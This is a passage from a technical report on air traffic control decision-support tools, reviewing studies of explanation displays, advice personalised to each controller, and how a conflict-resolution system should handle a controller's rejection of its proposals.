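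One controller saw no need for an explanation after rejecting a proposal, while another thought an explanation could completely change the decision. A "Why?" button, which one of the controllers suggested, would suit both. It would show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. The controllers were responding to an imagined situation, so their answers show what they expect to need, which may differ from what would help them.

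ARTIMATION tested explanations on a working display. Hurter and colleagues report the reactions of nine experts with more than ten years' experience, who used three displays in a one-hour simulation. The plain display showed only the solution, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas for safe paths and red areas for conflicting ones. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller did not act immediately.

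Eight of the nine preferred the plain display, mainly because they could decide faster with it. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were less one-sided:

| Statement | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
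| I understand why the system generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

Hurter and colleagues conclude that more explanation increases trust and awareness of the situation, but their evidence is weak, because the largest difference in confidence is three points in total across nine people. The fourth row is more important because it covers hard conflicts, where an explanation should help most. In these conflicts, neither explanatory display gave the controllers a better understanding of the reasons than the plain one. MAHALO, another European project, also found no overall effect of showing more of the system's reasoning.

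These results are evidence against dense displays, but they don't settle whether contrastive explanations work, because neither display started from the controller's own plan. The heat map showed everything the algorithm had explored, and the storyboard showed an alternative the algorithm had picked. Some of the problems were also specific to the design. Controllers had trouble telling the trajectories apart under the coloured areas, and red normally means they must act immediately.

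### How much warning controllers need

The CODA workshops of Veyrié and colleagues covered timing in more detail. Eight expert controllers took part in three rounds between November 2023 and October 2024, but the remarks on timing come from the last round, which had only two controllers. These two wanted to see changes in the assistant's behaviour five to six minutes ahead, because such changes affect the strategy they are forming for that period. They already found three minutes' notice uncomfortable. When the assistant was about to take over a task by itself, they considered five seconds far too short for a veto and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it.

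These figures may not apply to conflicts, which CODA leaves to the controller. If controllers need similar notice before changing their plan for a conflict, the system should propose an alternative for the head-on pair within the first two and a half minutes, while at least five minutes remain before the aircraft meet. A later proposal may still be necessary for safety, but one that only saves fuel is hardly worth the disruption.

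The workshops also led to a design for selective explanation. When CODA proposes to take over a task, a short notice gives the flight, the reason for acting now, what will happen if the controller does nothing, and the available responses. Further detail appears only on request. The design is untested, but most of it would suit a conflict proposal too, especially the consequence of doing nothing, which helps the controller judge whether the proposal can wait.

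### The number of options and high workload

After their experiment, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route of each kind, for example one north and one south of a storm. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, which might prompt the same questions that sketching routes had. The researchers did not test this idea, and they warned that people could fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one that wasn't shown.

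Each additional option also takes time to consider. At Chen and colleagues' average of 2.3 seconds per decision, three solutions would take about 7 seconds even if comparing them took no extra time, and the radio call would take another 10. If one of the options is the 5-degree turn, that leaves the controller about 3 seconds before the turn expires. In a busy sector, the system should therefore show only the controller's own plan and the best alternative of a different kind.

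High workload also makes controllers more willing to accept advice. Four of the nine experts in the ARTIMATION trial saw no use for a tool in conflicts between two aircraft, but they expected to accept its solutions more readily in complex, busy situations, when they have the least time to check them. Controllers in the trial feared that if they trusted the system enough, they might carry out its suggestions without checking and gradually lose their skills.

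A proposal that differs from the controller's plan burdens the controller even if they reject it. Most of the nine experts considered the system's solutions good but said that a mismatch forced them to think twice or even doubt their own solution. One was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because it might be hard to recover quickly if it went wrong.

When the controller's workload is high, the system should show fewer proposals, with shorter arguments, and set a higher standard for showing each one. An alternative that depends on an accurate wind forecast or a quick reply from the crew is unsuitable for a controller who has no time to question those assumptions. The system can hold back small improvements in fuel or delay until traffic eases, and discard them if they expire first. In the last seconds before a loss of separation, it should give the controller an instruction without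 a supporting argument.

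## Advice that resembles the controller's own solutions

If the system proposes the turn that the controller was about to give, the controller has no reason to reject it. Some researchers have therefore tried to make software solve conflicts the way its user does, and they call the degree of match strategic conformance. Westin's Delft doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), defines it by what the controller can observe, so a system that proposes the same 10-degree turn as the controller still conforms even if it uses a completely different calculation.

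Matching advice to a controller's own solutions makes sense only if the controller solves similar conflicts in much the same way each time, since otherwise there is no style to copy. Controllers also have to differ from one another, or one design would suit them all. Westin expects matching to help most where nobody can define a single best solution, which is true of many conflicts between two aircraft.

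### Replays, personal models and group models

The most exact way to match advice to a controller is to record how they solved a conflict and show them the same solution when the same conflict recurs. Real traffic never repeats that closely, so replays are useful only in a simulator, where researchers can test whether matching helps at all.

For new traffic, the system needs a model that predicts what the controller would do. *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* describes training a separate model for each of 12 novice participants. The models used neural networks that find patterns in images. The images showed which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict, and each model learned to predict the type, direction and size of the participant's instruction. These individual models predicted a participant's choices better than a model trained on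 everyone, and they worked best for participants who were consistent.

Personal models need a lot of data. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers on aligning advice with controllers' own decision patterns. It cites a study by Guleria and colleagues that recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, but the models still predicted only heading changes. In some of the other studies, controllers preferred level changes, which several of the personal models leave out.

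A group model pools the solutions of many controllers, so it needs less data from each of them, but it may not closely match any one controller's preferences. If 60% of controllers would turn the eastbound aircraft and 40% the westbound one, a model that picks the most common choice gives 40% of them a solution they would not have chosen.

### MUFASA

The European project MUFASA tested replayed solutions with 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, including three trainees about to finish their training and one tower controller. In the first week, each controller solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. In the final week, after two weeks of preparation, the controllers received advice they believed came from software. Half of it was their own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half was a colleague's solution, which was also safe but moved a different aircraft or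 used a different type or direction of manoeuvre.

The researchers disguised the repetition by rotating the traffic picture and renaming the entry and exit points. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each solution. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
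| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance and average response time are statistically significant. The higher acceptance is more useful, because the one second saved is small compared with the roughly ten seconds a radio call takes.

The controllers also refused their own solution in 64 of 256 cases. (Westin's description of the design, with eight replays for each of 16 controllers, implies only 128 cases, and the thesis does not explain the difference.) A model that imitates a controller will make some mistakes that a replay doesn't, so a 75% acceptance rate may be close to the best it can achieve. It could do slightly better by learning the controller's usual solution, because a replay sometimes repeats a choice that the controller already regretted.

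Controllers' own inconsistency probably explains many of these refusals. Westin analysed how controllers solved the same conflict four times without advice. They were consistent about the general approach, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but much less consistent about the direction and size of the turn. A controller who had turned an aircraft 10 degrees right three weeks earlier might now prefer 15 degrees left, and would mistake the replay for someone else's solution.

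Dislike of machines seems a weaker explanation. In a follow-up, Westin told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from software. They preferred the human adviser in a questionnaire, but the source made no clear difference to which advice they accepted. Five people are too few to rule out an effect. The instructions in the main experiment may also have encouraged refusals by describing the advice as always solving the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and inviting controllers to find their own solution.

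Controllers also accepted more of the advice in busy scenarios (74.6%) than in quiet ones (57.0%). This gap is almost the same as the one between advice based on their own solutions and advice based on a colleague's. Westin suggests that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. If time pressure can raise acceptance as much as a good match does, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the advice is good.

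*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that nine trainees in a smaller experiment also accepted matching advice more often. The 2025 survey gives the rates as 77.8% and 66.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### MAHALO

MUFASA showed what a perfect copy of a controller's solution could achieve, but a working system would have to generate its own advice. Its successor, MAHALO, built models to do this and also varied how much the display revealed about the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, December 2022) reports the results. Of the 34 controllers who took part, two were excluded because of data errors, leaving 18 in the Italian simulation and 14 in the Swedish one.

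Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a heading for each conflict. The advice came from three kinds of model:

- A personal model reproduced the controller's own preferences.
- A group model learned from the solutions of all the controllers, 720 of them for the Italian simulation and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
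- An optimised model ignored the controllers' solutions and used reinforcement learning to avoid a loss of separation with as little detour as possible.

The display also had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text that explained the solution and gave the separation it aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, with the aircraft at an angle of 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other.

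The kind of model mattered, but its effect changed from one simulation and conflict to the next.

| Simulation and conflict angle | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised |
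| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

The controllers' changes to the advice followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they altered the separation by an average of 0.5 miles for optimised advice and 1.6 miles for personal advice. In the Swedish version of that conflict, the averages were 2.0 miles for optimised advice and 0.7 miles for personal advice. These figures can't be compared with MUFASA's acceptance rates, because the Italian controllers had no reject button and could only accept the advice as it stood or change it before accepting it.

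Part of the inconsistency comes from the optimised model, which behaved differently in each country. In Italy it acted early, with turns of about 15 degrees and fairly tight separation. In Sweden it acted much later and left more room. Personal advice was therefore compared with a very different alternative in each country, which could easily produce different results.

The personal models were an even bigger problem. The researchers had meant to train a neural network for each controller but had too little data for it to learn reliably, so they built the models by hand from patterns in the six solutions each controller had given to the same conflict. Only a few controllers were highly consistent; most varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they achieved. In the Italian 68-degree conflict with the plainest display, controllers rated the personal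 advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. Because the personal advice did not match as intended, this part of the experiment provides little evidence about whether matching works.

### Transparency and the separation margin

In MAHALO, the transparency of the display had no significant main effect on whether controllers accepted advice. The data leaned towards less acceptance with fuller displays, though the researchers had expected more. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information let controllers compare the separation the advice aimed for with the margin they preferred, which gave those who found it too small or too large a reason to change it.

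To examine this, they split each group of controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged (a median change of zero), while the other half changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. In the Swedish version, the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 miles. The closer half also tended to rate the advice as easier to understand, although both halves saw the same display.

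The statistical evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. Each half contained only seven or nine controllers. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences, one in the opposite direction. The separation margin is still a believable cause because it can explain both the controllers' changes and the odd effect of transparency.

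Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should support an informed decision, which may be to reject the advice. If a controller sees that the advice leaves 6.6 miles of separation and rejects it because they want 10, the display has still succeeded, because the controller understood it.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws 20 guidelines from the project. It concludes that personalisation increases acceptance and reduces the need for explanations, and that advice based on a group's preferences brings no added benefit. The Swedish results give some support to the first conclusion, but the Italian 68-degree conflict contradicts it. The second conclusion is too broad, since group advice did well in the Swedish 134-degree conflict.

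### JARVIS and other recent work

A later European project, JARVIS, had more data and divided the work between programs differently. TESLA computes conflict-free solutions, and CORA ranks them by what controllers would prefer. The French civil aviation university ENAC developed the assistant with Airbus Defence and Space. According to ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024), 40 qualified controllers and students supplied about 1,500 conflicts in more than 50 hours of simulation.

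Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight controllers with more than ten years' experience tried the assistant in March 2025. They worked with TESLA alone, with a ranking based on expert judgement, and with a ranking learned from decisions controllers had made in a simulator. Those decisions covered fewer than 40 conflicts per person on average, so the data suit a group model much better than a personal one.

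The comparison with expert judgement is the best feature of the design. If a few rules written by experienced controllers produce an equally acceptable ranking, collecting 1,500 conflicts was unnecessary. ENAC (2025) planned another session for May and promised results by the end of that year. Neither ENAC's announcement nor Unmanned Airspace's report gives an acceptance rate, so JARVIS has a better experimental design but does not yet provide evidence for personalised advice.

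The survey describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues in which controllers saw advice that followed their usual behaviour, advice that minimised travel time, and a compromise between the two. They liked the matching advice best, the compromise almost as much, and the quickest solution least. If that result holds up, a system can match controllers' habits less closely to reduce travel time without losing much acceptance.

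In another comparison, of only two controllers, the more experienced one accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The less experienced controller was less consistent and sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it was more efficient. Matching the controller's own solution may therefore matter most to experts, who are also the easiest to model but may need advice least.

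### The lost second opinion

Higher acceptance is useful because advice that controllers keep rejecting can add more work than it saves. Westin sees the greatest benefit when a centre first introduces a system, because controllers who refuse to use it won't find out whether it is any good.

The system is meant to catch what the controller misses, but a perfect copy of the controller would miss the same things. Suppose a controller's usual solution has a serious flaw in 5 conflicts out of 100. If an independent system offered a sound alternative each time, and its advice was accepted as often as a colleague's was in MUFASA, it would correct about three of them. A system that replayed the controller's own solutions would correct none, and would probably make matters worse, because a controller with doubts would see the software recommend the same solution.

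The five flawed plans and the assumption of equal acceptance are only illustrative. The MUFASA experiment can't provide better numbers, because all of its advice was workable and refusing it was never a mistake. It measured how willing controllers were to take advice but didn't test whether they could tell good advice from bad.

Imitation can also preserve bad habits. If a controller regularly solves head-on conflicts with a 5-degree turn at 120 miles, a personal model will learn to propose that turn despite its thin margin. The model cannot distinguish turns that worked because they were good from turns that worked because the wind forecast happened to be accurate. A group model dilutes one person's habits but reproduces those that most of the group shares.

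Controllers may also scrutinize familiar advice less. If a personal model fails to account for a third aircraft, its proposal still looks like something the controller would do. The survey warns that a system designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive, and notes that few studies of controllers have examined this. Westin makes the related ethical point that a good match can increase trust regardless of how reliable the system is.

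Personalized advice also causes difficulties for the rest of the team. Training makes the methods of tactical and planning controllers more alike so that each can anticipate the other. If every controller has a personal model, the advice for the same aircraft may change at the end of a shift only because a different controller has taken over. A system that behaves differently for each user is also harder to certify.

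These objections apply most strongly to full imitation. They are much weaker when the system uses the controller's preferences only to choose among equally safe solutions. In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues similarly recommend that a system aim for the best solution, adjust it to the individual where feasible, and explain any advice that goes against the controller's preference.

### An optimiser with a few adjustable settings

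Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the software optimises the solution and the controller adjusts a few of its settings. They consider the separation margin the most promising one. For the head-on pair, the system would look for the smallest turn that gives at least the chosen margin:

| Chosen margin | Smallest whole-degree turn | Closest approach | Added distance |
|---|---|---|---|
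| 7 miles | 7 degrees | 7.3 miles | 0.9 miles |
| 10 miles | 10 degrees | 10.5 miles | 1.9 miles |
| 20 miles | 20 degrees | 20.8 miles | 7.7 miles |

A controller who likes to leave 10 miles would get the 10-degree turn they had in mind. The flight would take about seven seconds longer than with a 7-mile setting. If a third aircraft blocks that turn, the optimiser proposes something else, whereas a replay would still show the blocked turn. The setting removes differences of a few degrees between the controller's solution and the system's, but the system can still propose moving a different aircraft.

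The setting needs a lower limit, or a controller could use it to bring back the narrow margins that make imitation risky. Erzberger and colleagues' buffer would put that limit at 7 miles. An upper limit is also sensible, because a 20-mile margin adds almost 8 miles to the flight, as the table shows, and in dense traffic it could leave the optimiser with no solution.

A controller's preferred margin between aircraft is much easier to estimate than their whole style of solving conflicts. MAHALO's six solutions per conflict were too few to train a personal model, but the researchers could still calculate each controller's average margin from them. The system could suggest that average as a starting value for the controller to confirm or change. A single value may be too crude, because a controller might want 7 miles between crossing aircraft and 10 between aircraft that meet head-on. Controllers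 also differ in their priorities, and some care more about which aircraft to move than about the margin. A second setting could therefore rank the types of manoeuvre, for example level changes before turns.

Guleria and colleagues' compromise works differently. Their method generates candidates between the controller's usual solution and the optimal one, scores each of them for conformance and efficiency, and selects the highest weighted total:

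total = b × conformance + (1 − b) × efficiency

The balancing factor b runs from 0 for the most efficient solution to 1 for the closest match to the controller's own. Blending works when the two solutions differ only in degree, such as turns of 7 and 10 degrees in the same direction, but it fails when they differ in kind. For example, averaging a 10-degree left turn and a 10-degree right turn gives no turn. Every candidate therefore needs a separation check, and the system should blend only solutions that move the same aircraft in the same direction.

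Controllers could also state their preferences in words. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to filter and rank a solver's solutions according to plain-language rules. A rule might be "avoid descents when the sector below is busy". The method succeeded in most tests, but the rules and solutions were artificial and no controllers took part. A misread rule can hide a good option, but it can't introduce an unsafe one if every solution on the list has already passed the separation check.

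The survey suggests that a new system start with highly personal advice and slowly move towards more efficient solutions as controllers get used to it. This might win early acceptance without making the system imitate controllers permanently. But the advice would change just as controllers had learned to accept it at a glance, and they might not notice the change. The system should show the current setting and let the controller approve each change.

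Nobody in these projects has tested adjustable settings with controllers handling traffic. A good experiment would compare these settings with a fixed optimiser and a personal model, and would include some conflicts in which the controller's usual solution is unsafe. Those conflicts would show whether the adjusted advice still gives the controller a second opinion, which an acceptance rate alone cannot show.

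## What the system does after a rejection

Controllers often reject computed solutions, even from a tool they rate highly. In August 2012, NASA simulated five busy high-altitude sectors around Cleveland with about 50% more traffic than usual. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, describes how five radar controllers used the auto resolver, a program that searched for a solution when asked. About half of the aircraft could receive a new route by datalink, and the controllers had to instruct the rest by voice. In six 40-minute runs, the controllers saw 258 solutions, accepted 118 (46%) and rejected 140 (54%).

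### What the controllers refused, and what they did next

Controllers rejected more solutions when accepting one meant extra work or when another controller would soon be responsible for the aircraft.

| Factor | Rejected | Rejected in the opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft to be moved had no datalink | 74% | 47% |
| Another controller owned the aircraft | 75% | 51% |
| The loss of separation would occur outside the sector | 67% | 45% |

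A voice instruction takes a radio call and then an entry in the system, and moving another controller's aircraft takes coordination. This work is unrelated to the quality of the trajectory. The percentages are rough, though, and imply that only about 35 of the 258 solutions moved another controller's aircraft. Homola and colleagues also examined each factor separately, although the factors overlap.

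The resolver found no solution within its limits for 72 of 354 requests (20%). The controller accepted a solution for only a third of all requests.

The researchers reviewed video, voice recordings and flight paths for all 140 rejections. Most often, the controller then tried a solution for the other aircraft in the pair. The next most common action was a clearance in a different dimension, typically a level change after the resolver had proposed a turn. Third most often, the controller let the conflict continue until another sector took over the aircraft. Some controllers asked the resolver again about the same aircraft or gave a different version of the proposed manoeuvre, such as a left turn instead of a right one. A few conflicts disappeared without any action.

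Despite these refusals, the controllers rated their confidence in the resolver's solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and nobody gave less than 4. Two of the five ranked it first among their tools, and the other three ranked it second. They kept using it at a steady rate, with an average of 43 solutions displayed per run. The six runs totaled only four hours, so these results do not show what would happen over months.

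Homola and colleagues suggest that the controllers were sometimes "testing the waters" by requesting a solution to see how it would fit the traffic before choosing something else. In these cases the proposal has already served its purpose, so the rejection is not a sign of failure.

### What a rejection can mean

The same click can therefore have several meanings, and each calls for a different response.

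| Meaning | What the operator may do next | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aircraft | Tests or clears the other aircraft | Search for solutions that move only the other aircraft |
| Wrong manoeuvre | Changes the level instead of the heading | Search within that dimension |
| Not now | Leaves both aircraft alone and watches them | Keep the conflict on display and calculate the latest time to act |
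| Not mine to solve | Hands the aircraft over or calls the next sector | Pass the conflict to the responsible controller |
| Unsafe | Avoids a certain level or area | Exclude it from every later search |
| Only asking | Carries on with the original plan | Check that plan and propose nothing more |

Part of the "wrong aircraft" problem is predictable. In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues examined which aircraft the controllers moved. When only one aircraft in a pair had datalink, controllers moved that one in 56% of cases and the other in 38%. When one aircraft was level and the other was climbing or descending, they usually moved the latter. However, controllers mostly invoked the resolver by clicking on a particular aircraft, and some of those who then tried the other one were probably comparing the two rather than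 objecting to the first.

The "wrong manoeuvre" refusals have a similar explanation. Most of the resolver's first suggestions were route changes, but 61% of the clearances controllers used to solve conflicts in these runs were level changes.

The clearest example of "not now" comes from another part of the simulation, in which software resolved conflicts by itself and sent the instructions to the aircraft. Controllers could block it from sending messages to selected aircraft. Hunt, Homola and colleagues report in *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition* that controllers in two sectors did this for 40 conflicts. In 19 of these, they only waited, mostly because they judged the alert to be false. Blocking is an override, but a controller who rejects a proposal may well have the same reason for waiting.

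"Not mine to solve" carries the greatest risk, because two controllers can each expect the other to act. The simulation produced 727 pairs of conflicting aircraft but 1,073 displayed conflicts, because many pairs appeared on more than one controller's screen. In one case, a departing aircraft climbed into the path of another. A controller in a neighbouring sector asked the resolver for a solution three times and got none. The controller responsible for the airspace did not use the resolver, and the aircraft lost separation. Homola and colleagues reasonably conclude that the tool did not cause this. Still, the three failed searches strongly suggested that the conflict was difficult, and the software could easily have alerted the responsible controller to them.

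The researchers sorted the rejections by what controllers did next, so the results don't show how many solutions the controllers considered unsafe. Better evidence on the reasons for rejection comes from a live trial of Dynamic Weather Routes, a program that looks for quicker routes around storms for aircraft already in flight. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes its first three months of use by dispatchers and the staff who coordinate with air traffic control. The main reasons for rejecting a route were that it crossed streams of arriving aircraft, contradicted an official reroute, passed too close to the weather or led through a crowded sector.

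When the controller gives no reason, the system has to make the guess that does the least harm if wrong. If it assumes "not now" but the controller meant "unsafe", it will show a dangerous solution again later, probably at a busier moment. If it assumes "unsafe" but the controller meant "not now", it withholds a useful solution that the controller can still request. The safer default is therefore to withhold the solution and keep the conflict open.

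### Five states of a proposal

To respond consistently, the system can keep each proposal in one of five states.

| State | How a proposal enters it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | It passes the separation check, and the operator has requested it or it justifies an interruption | Rechecks it at every update and counts down to its expiry time |
| Accepted | The operator accepts it and it passes a final check | Sends the clearance or waits for the operator to give it, then monitors the aircraft |
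| Modified | The operator changes any part of it | Treats the result as the operator's plan and checks all of it again |
| Rejected | The operator refuses it or gives a clearance that rules it out | Adopts the operator's plan and follows the steps in the next section |
| Expired | Its time runs out or it fails a recheck | Removes it visibly and leaves the conflict open |

The system should not count an expired proposal as a rejection. In the American Airlines trial, the program proposed routes for 637 flights, but staff had time to evaluate only 156. They found 71 of those routes (45%) acceptable, so many of the 481 they didn't evaluate were probably acceptable too. A system that counted unanswered proposals as rejections would have withheld those routes unnecessarily.

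Even after the operator accepts a new route, the aircraft might not fly it. In the trial, the airline's coordinator, the dispatcher, the flight crew and the air traffic controller all had to agree. McNally and colleagues could attribute only 11 reroutes to the program, which saved 78 minutes of flying in total. Controllers sometimes cleared an aircraft onto a similar route that rejoined the original one at a different point. The system should therefore update its plan from the clearance the controller gives, even if it differs slightly from the route the operator accepted.

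The system also has to check that the aircraft complies. *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks* (Shieff, 2026) reports that the FAA warned in January 2026 that crews in and near the oceanic airspace controlled from Gander, Canada, were responding late or incorrectly to routes sent by datalink. Controllers had to intervene to keep aircraft from leaving their routes. If a crew replies that it cannot comply, the proposal changes from accepted to rejected, and the controller has less time to resolve the conflict.

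Both NASA studies count modified solutions as accepted, which is sensible for measuring whether a tool is useful. But the distinction between modified and unmodified solutions matters for safety, because the system has not yet checked the modified trajectory.

### From the refusal to the next plan

EASA's corollary to HF-05 requires a system to act upon a rejection without specifying how. The following steps would do so:

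1. Take the operator's plan as the new baseline. If the operator has not revealed a plan, use the current clearances and treat the conflict as unsolved.
2. Check the baseline against all traffic, with the usual allowances for wind and delay.
3. If it passes, monitor it without further comment. If it fails, show where and look for the smallest repair.
4. If the operator wants another solution, search within the constraint they have stated.
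5. Hold back the refused proposal unless something material changes.
6. Keep all safety alerts running.
7. Send the operator's plan to the sectors it affects, and withdraw any request to them that depended on the refused proposal.

The first step only works if the system can represent plans it could not have produced itself. For example, controllers often stop a climb at a temporary level until another aircraft has passed overhead. Mercer and colleagues note that software has difficulty with this technique, partly because climbs in stages are hard to send by datalink. The system must be able to predict such a climb even if it can't propose one. Otherwise, it will keep warning about a conflict the controller has already solved.

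When Agent Mallard's simulation predicts a conflict, it inserts corrective manoeuvres into the part of the plan that causes the problem and leaves the rest unchanged. Kent and colleagues call this "Plan Splicing". Mallard repairs its own plans this way, but an adviser could do the same with the controller's plan. It would then not use a flaw in the last part of that plan as a reason to repeat the rejected proposal.

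NASA's resolver offers a quick way to state a constraint for the search in step 4. Clicking on an aircraft's altitude made the resolver look for level changes first, and clicking on its route control made it look for turns. Clicking on the conflict warning beside an aircraft told the resolver to move that aircraft in any way, and clicking on the conflict list expressed no preference. The resolver could return something else if it found nothing suitable. After a rejection, the controller's choice should be binding, because a controller who has asked for a level change and gets another turn has to reject the same idea twice.

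A strict search will fail more often, because each constraint removes options and the resolver already found nothing for one request in five. When it fails, the controller can decide whether to relax a constraint. The system should display a second alternative only when the controller asks for one. Controllers in the simulation often looked for another solution after a refusal, but they started those searches themselves.

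The hold on a refused proposal should cover every solution that moves the same aircraft in the same dimension and direction. Otherwise, the system could replace a refused 8-degree right turn with a 7-degree one. A change is material if the operator's plan no longer passes the separation check, if a known restriction ends, or if the benefit grows well beyond both the prediction error and the benefit the operator already turned down. The operator can lift the hold at any time by asking.

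When the system holds back proposals, it must never hold back warnings too. In NASA's fully automated version, after a controller took over and blocked messages to an aircraft, the display still showed the heading that the short-range safety program had calculated. The controller could use the heading or ignore it.

The last step matters when the system or the controller has already discussed the proposal with another sector. If the next sector has agreed to accept an aircraft 1,000 feet lower, its controller may be keeping that level free. If the proposal is then rejected, someone has to release the level, and software can do this more reliably than a busy controller.

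### The head-on pair after a refused descent

In the head-on example, suppose the level below is free. The controller has tested a 10-degree right turn for the eastbound aircraft and asks whether there is a better solution. The system offers a 1,000-foot descent, which would avoid 14 seconds of delay and probably save a few kilograms of fuel.

| Time | Event | Response of the system |
|---|---|---|
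| 0:00 | The controller asks for an alternative | Shows the descent |
| 0:15 | The controller rejects it without giving a reason | Adopts the 10-degree turn, checks it against all traffic and holds back descents by the eastbound aircraft |
| 0:20 | The controller calls the crew | Keeps the conflict on display and marks the turn as pending |
| 0:30 | The aircraft starts to turn | Predicts a closest approach of 9.8 miles and marks the conflict as being solved |
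| 7:30 | The aircraft pass each other | Monitors the return to the route, then closes the conflict |

The controller asked for the alternative, rejected it after 15 seconds and called the crew 5 seconds later. The 20-second delay reduced separation by about half a mile. That loss is harmless with a 10-degree turn but would have used up the entire margin of a 5-degree turn.

Another aircraft may distract the controller after the refusal, so that the controller never calls the crew. The 10-degree turn gives at least 7 miles of separation if it starts by 2:29, and at least 5 miles if it starts by 3:55. A reminder at 2:08 would leave the 20.5 seconds before 2:29 that Chen and colleagues allow for a slow decision and a slow call. It should mention only the controller's own turn, since the controller can recognise and carry out that plan most quickly.

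If the turn cannot start until 3:00, a 10-degree turn gives only 6.3 miles. The smallest whole-degree turn that still gives 7 miles is 12 degrees, and the system should propose it first because it keeps the controller's choice of aircraft and direction. The system may also show the descent again, because the controller rejected it when a 10-degree turn still left plenty of room. Closer to the loss of separation, the rules for urgent conflicts apply instead.

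The check against all traffic can also reveal a problem the controller missed. Suppose a third aircraft is also flying east at the same level, on a parallel track 14 miles to the right of the eastbound aircraft in the conflict. The 10-degree turn would take the aircraft in the conflict up to 10.6 miles to the right of its route, and it could pass 3.4 miles from the third one. The system can repair the plan by keeping the 10-degree right turn and adding an instruction to fly parallel to the original route after about five minutes. The aircraft then stays 7 miles from both of the others, and the controller can still give the first instruction immediately. This is better than proposing the descent again, which would respond to a real danger but discard the controller's plan.

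### Repeating too much and saying too little

If a system keeps repeating a rejected proposal, the controller has to reject it each time, which takes attention away from other traffic. After a few repetitions, controllers may start to dismiss everything the system displays, including warnings. The program in the American Airlines trial avoided this by sounding an alert only when a flight first appeared on its list, which it updated every 12 seconds. If it had sounded an alert at every update, a flight that stayed on the list for ten minutes would have caused 50 alerts. The staff liked the single sound because they could do other work until they heard it.

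The system can also fail in the opposite way: after a refusal, it stops looking for solutions or checking the conflict, and nothing on the screen shows this. The controller may then assume that the absence of warnings means the plan is safe. EASA's objective for abnormal situations, HF-06, says that a system going out of service should make the operator aware of the consequences, because the operator will know about only some of them. A refusal is routine, but the operator also needs to know what the system is still doing. A short label such as "right 10, monitoring" would be enough.

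A refusal should cover one proposal for one conflict and leave everything else running. NASA's blocking command instead stopped every message from the software to an aircraft, including routine instructions to change radio frequency, until the controller entered a second command to lift the block. Hunt and colleagues point out that the controller also had to monitor the blocked aircraft, which the software would otherwise have done. A controller who only wanted to prevent one turn therefore took on several other tasks.

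### Old proposals and contradictory instructions

A proposal that the operator puts aside for later loses value over time. In the American Airlines trial, the possible saving was usually greatest when a flight first appeared on the list. Staff noted that one reroute would have saved 2.9 minutes at first but only 1.2 by the time the aircraft received it. The delay before anyone looked at a route usually reduced the saving by a few minutes, and in some cases by around ten. In response, McNally and colleagues let users set a later starting point for the manoeuvre, so the program could calculate a route that would still be valid after the necessary phone calls.

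If an operator chooses "not now", the system should store the general idea of the proposal and discard the specific trajectory. Before it shows the proposal again, it has to compute a new trajectory from the aircraft's current positions and compare it with the operator's current plan. If the new trajectory offers no benefit, the operator doesn't need to see it.

Contradictory instructions can arise even when the controller and the software have both detected the conflict. In Hunt and colleagues' study, a controller solved a conflict with a new clearance, but the alert came back a few seconds later because the software did not allow for the time the pilot needed to carry out the clearance. The controller said, "Pretty sure that's the guy I just fixed", and blocked the software before it could send the aircraft a different instruction.

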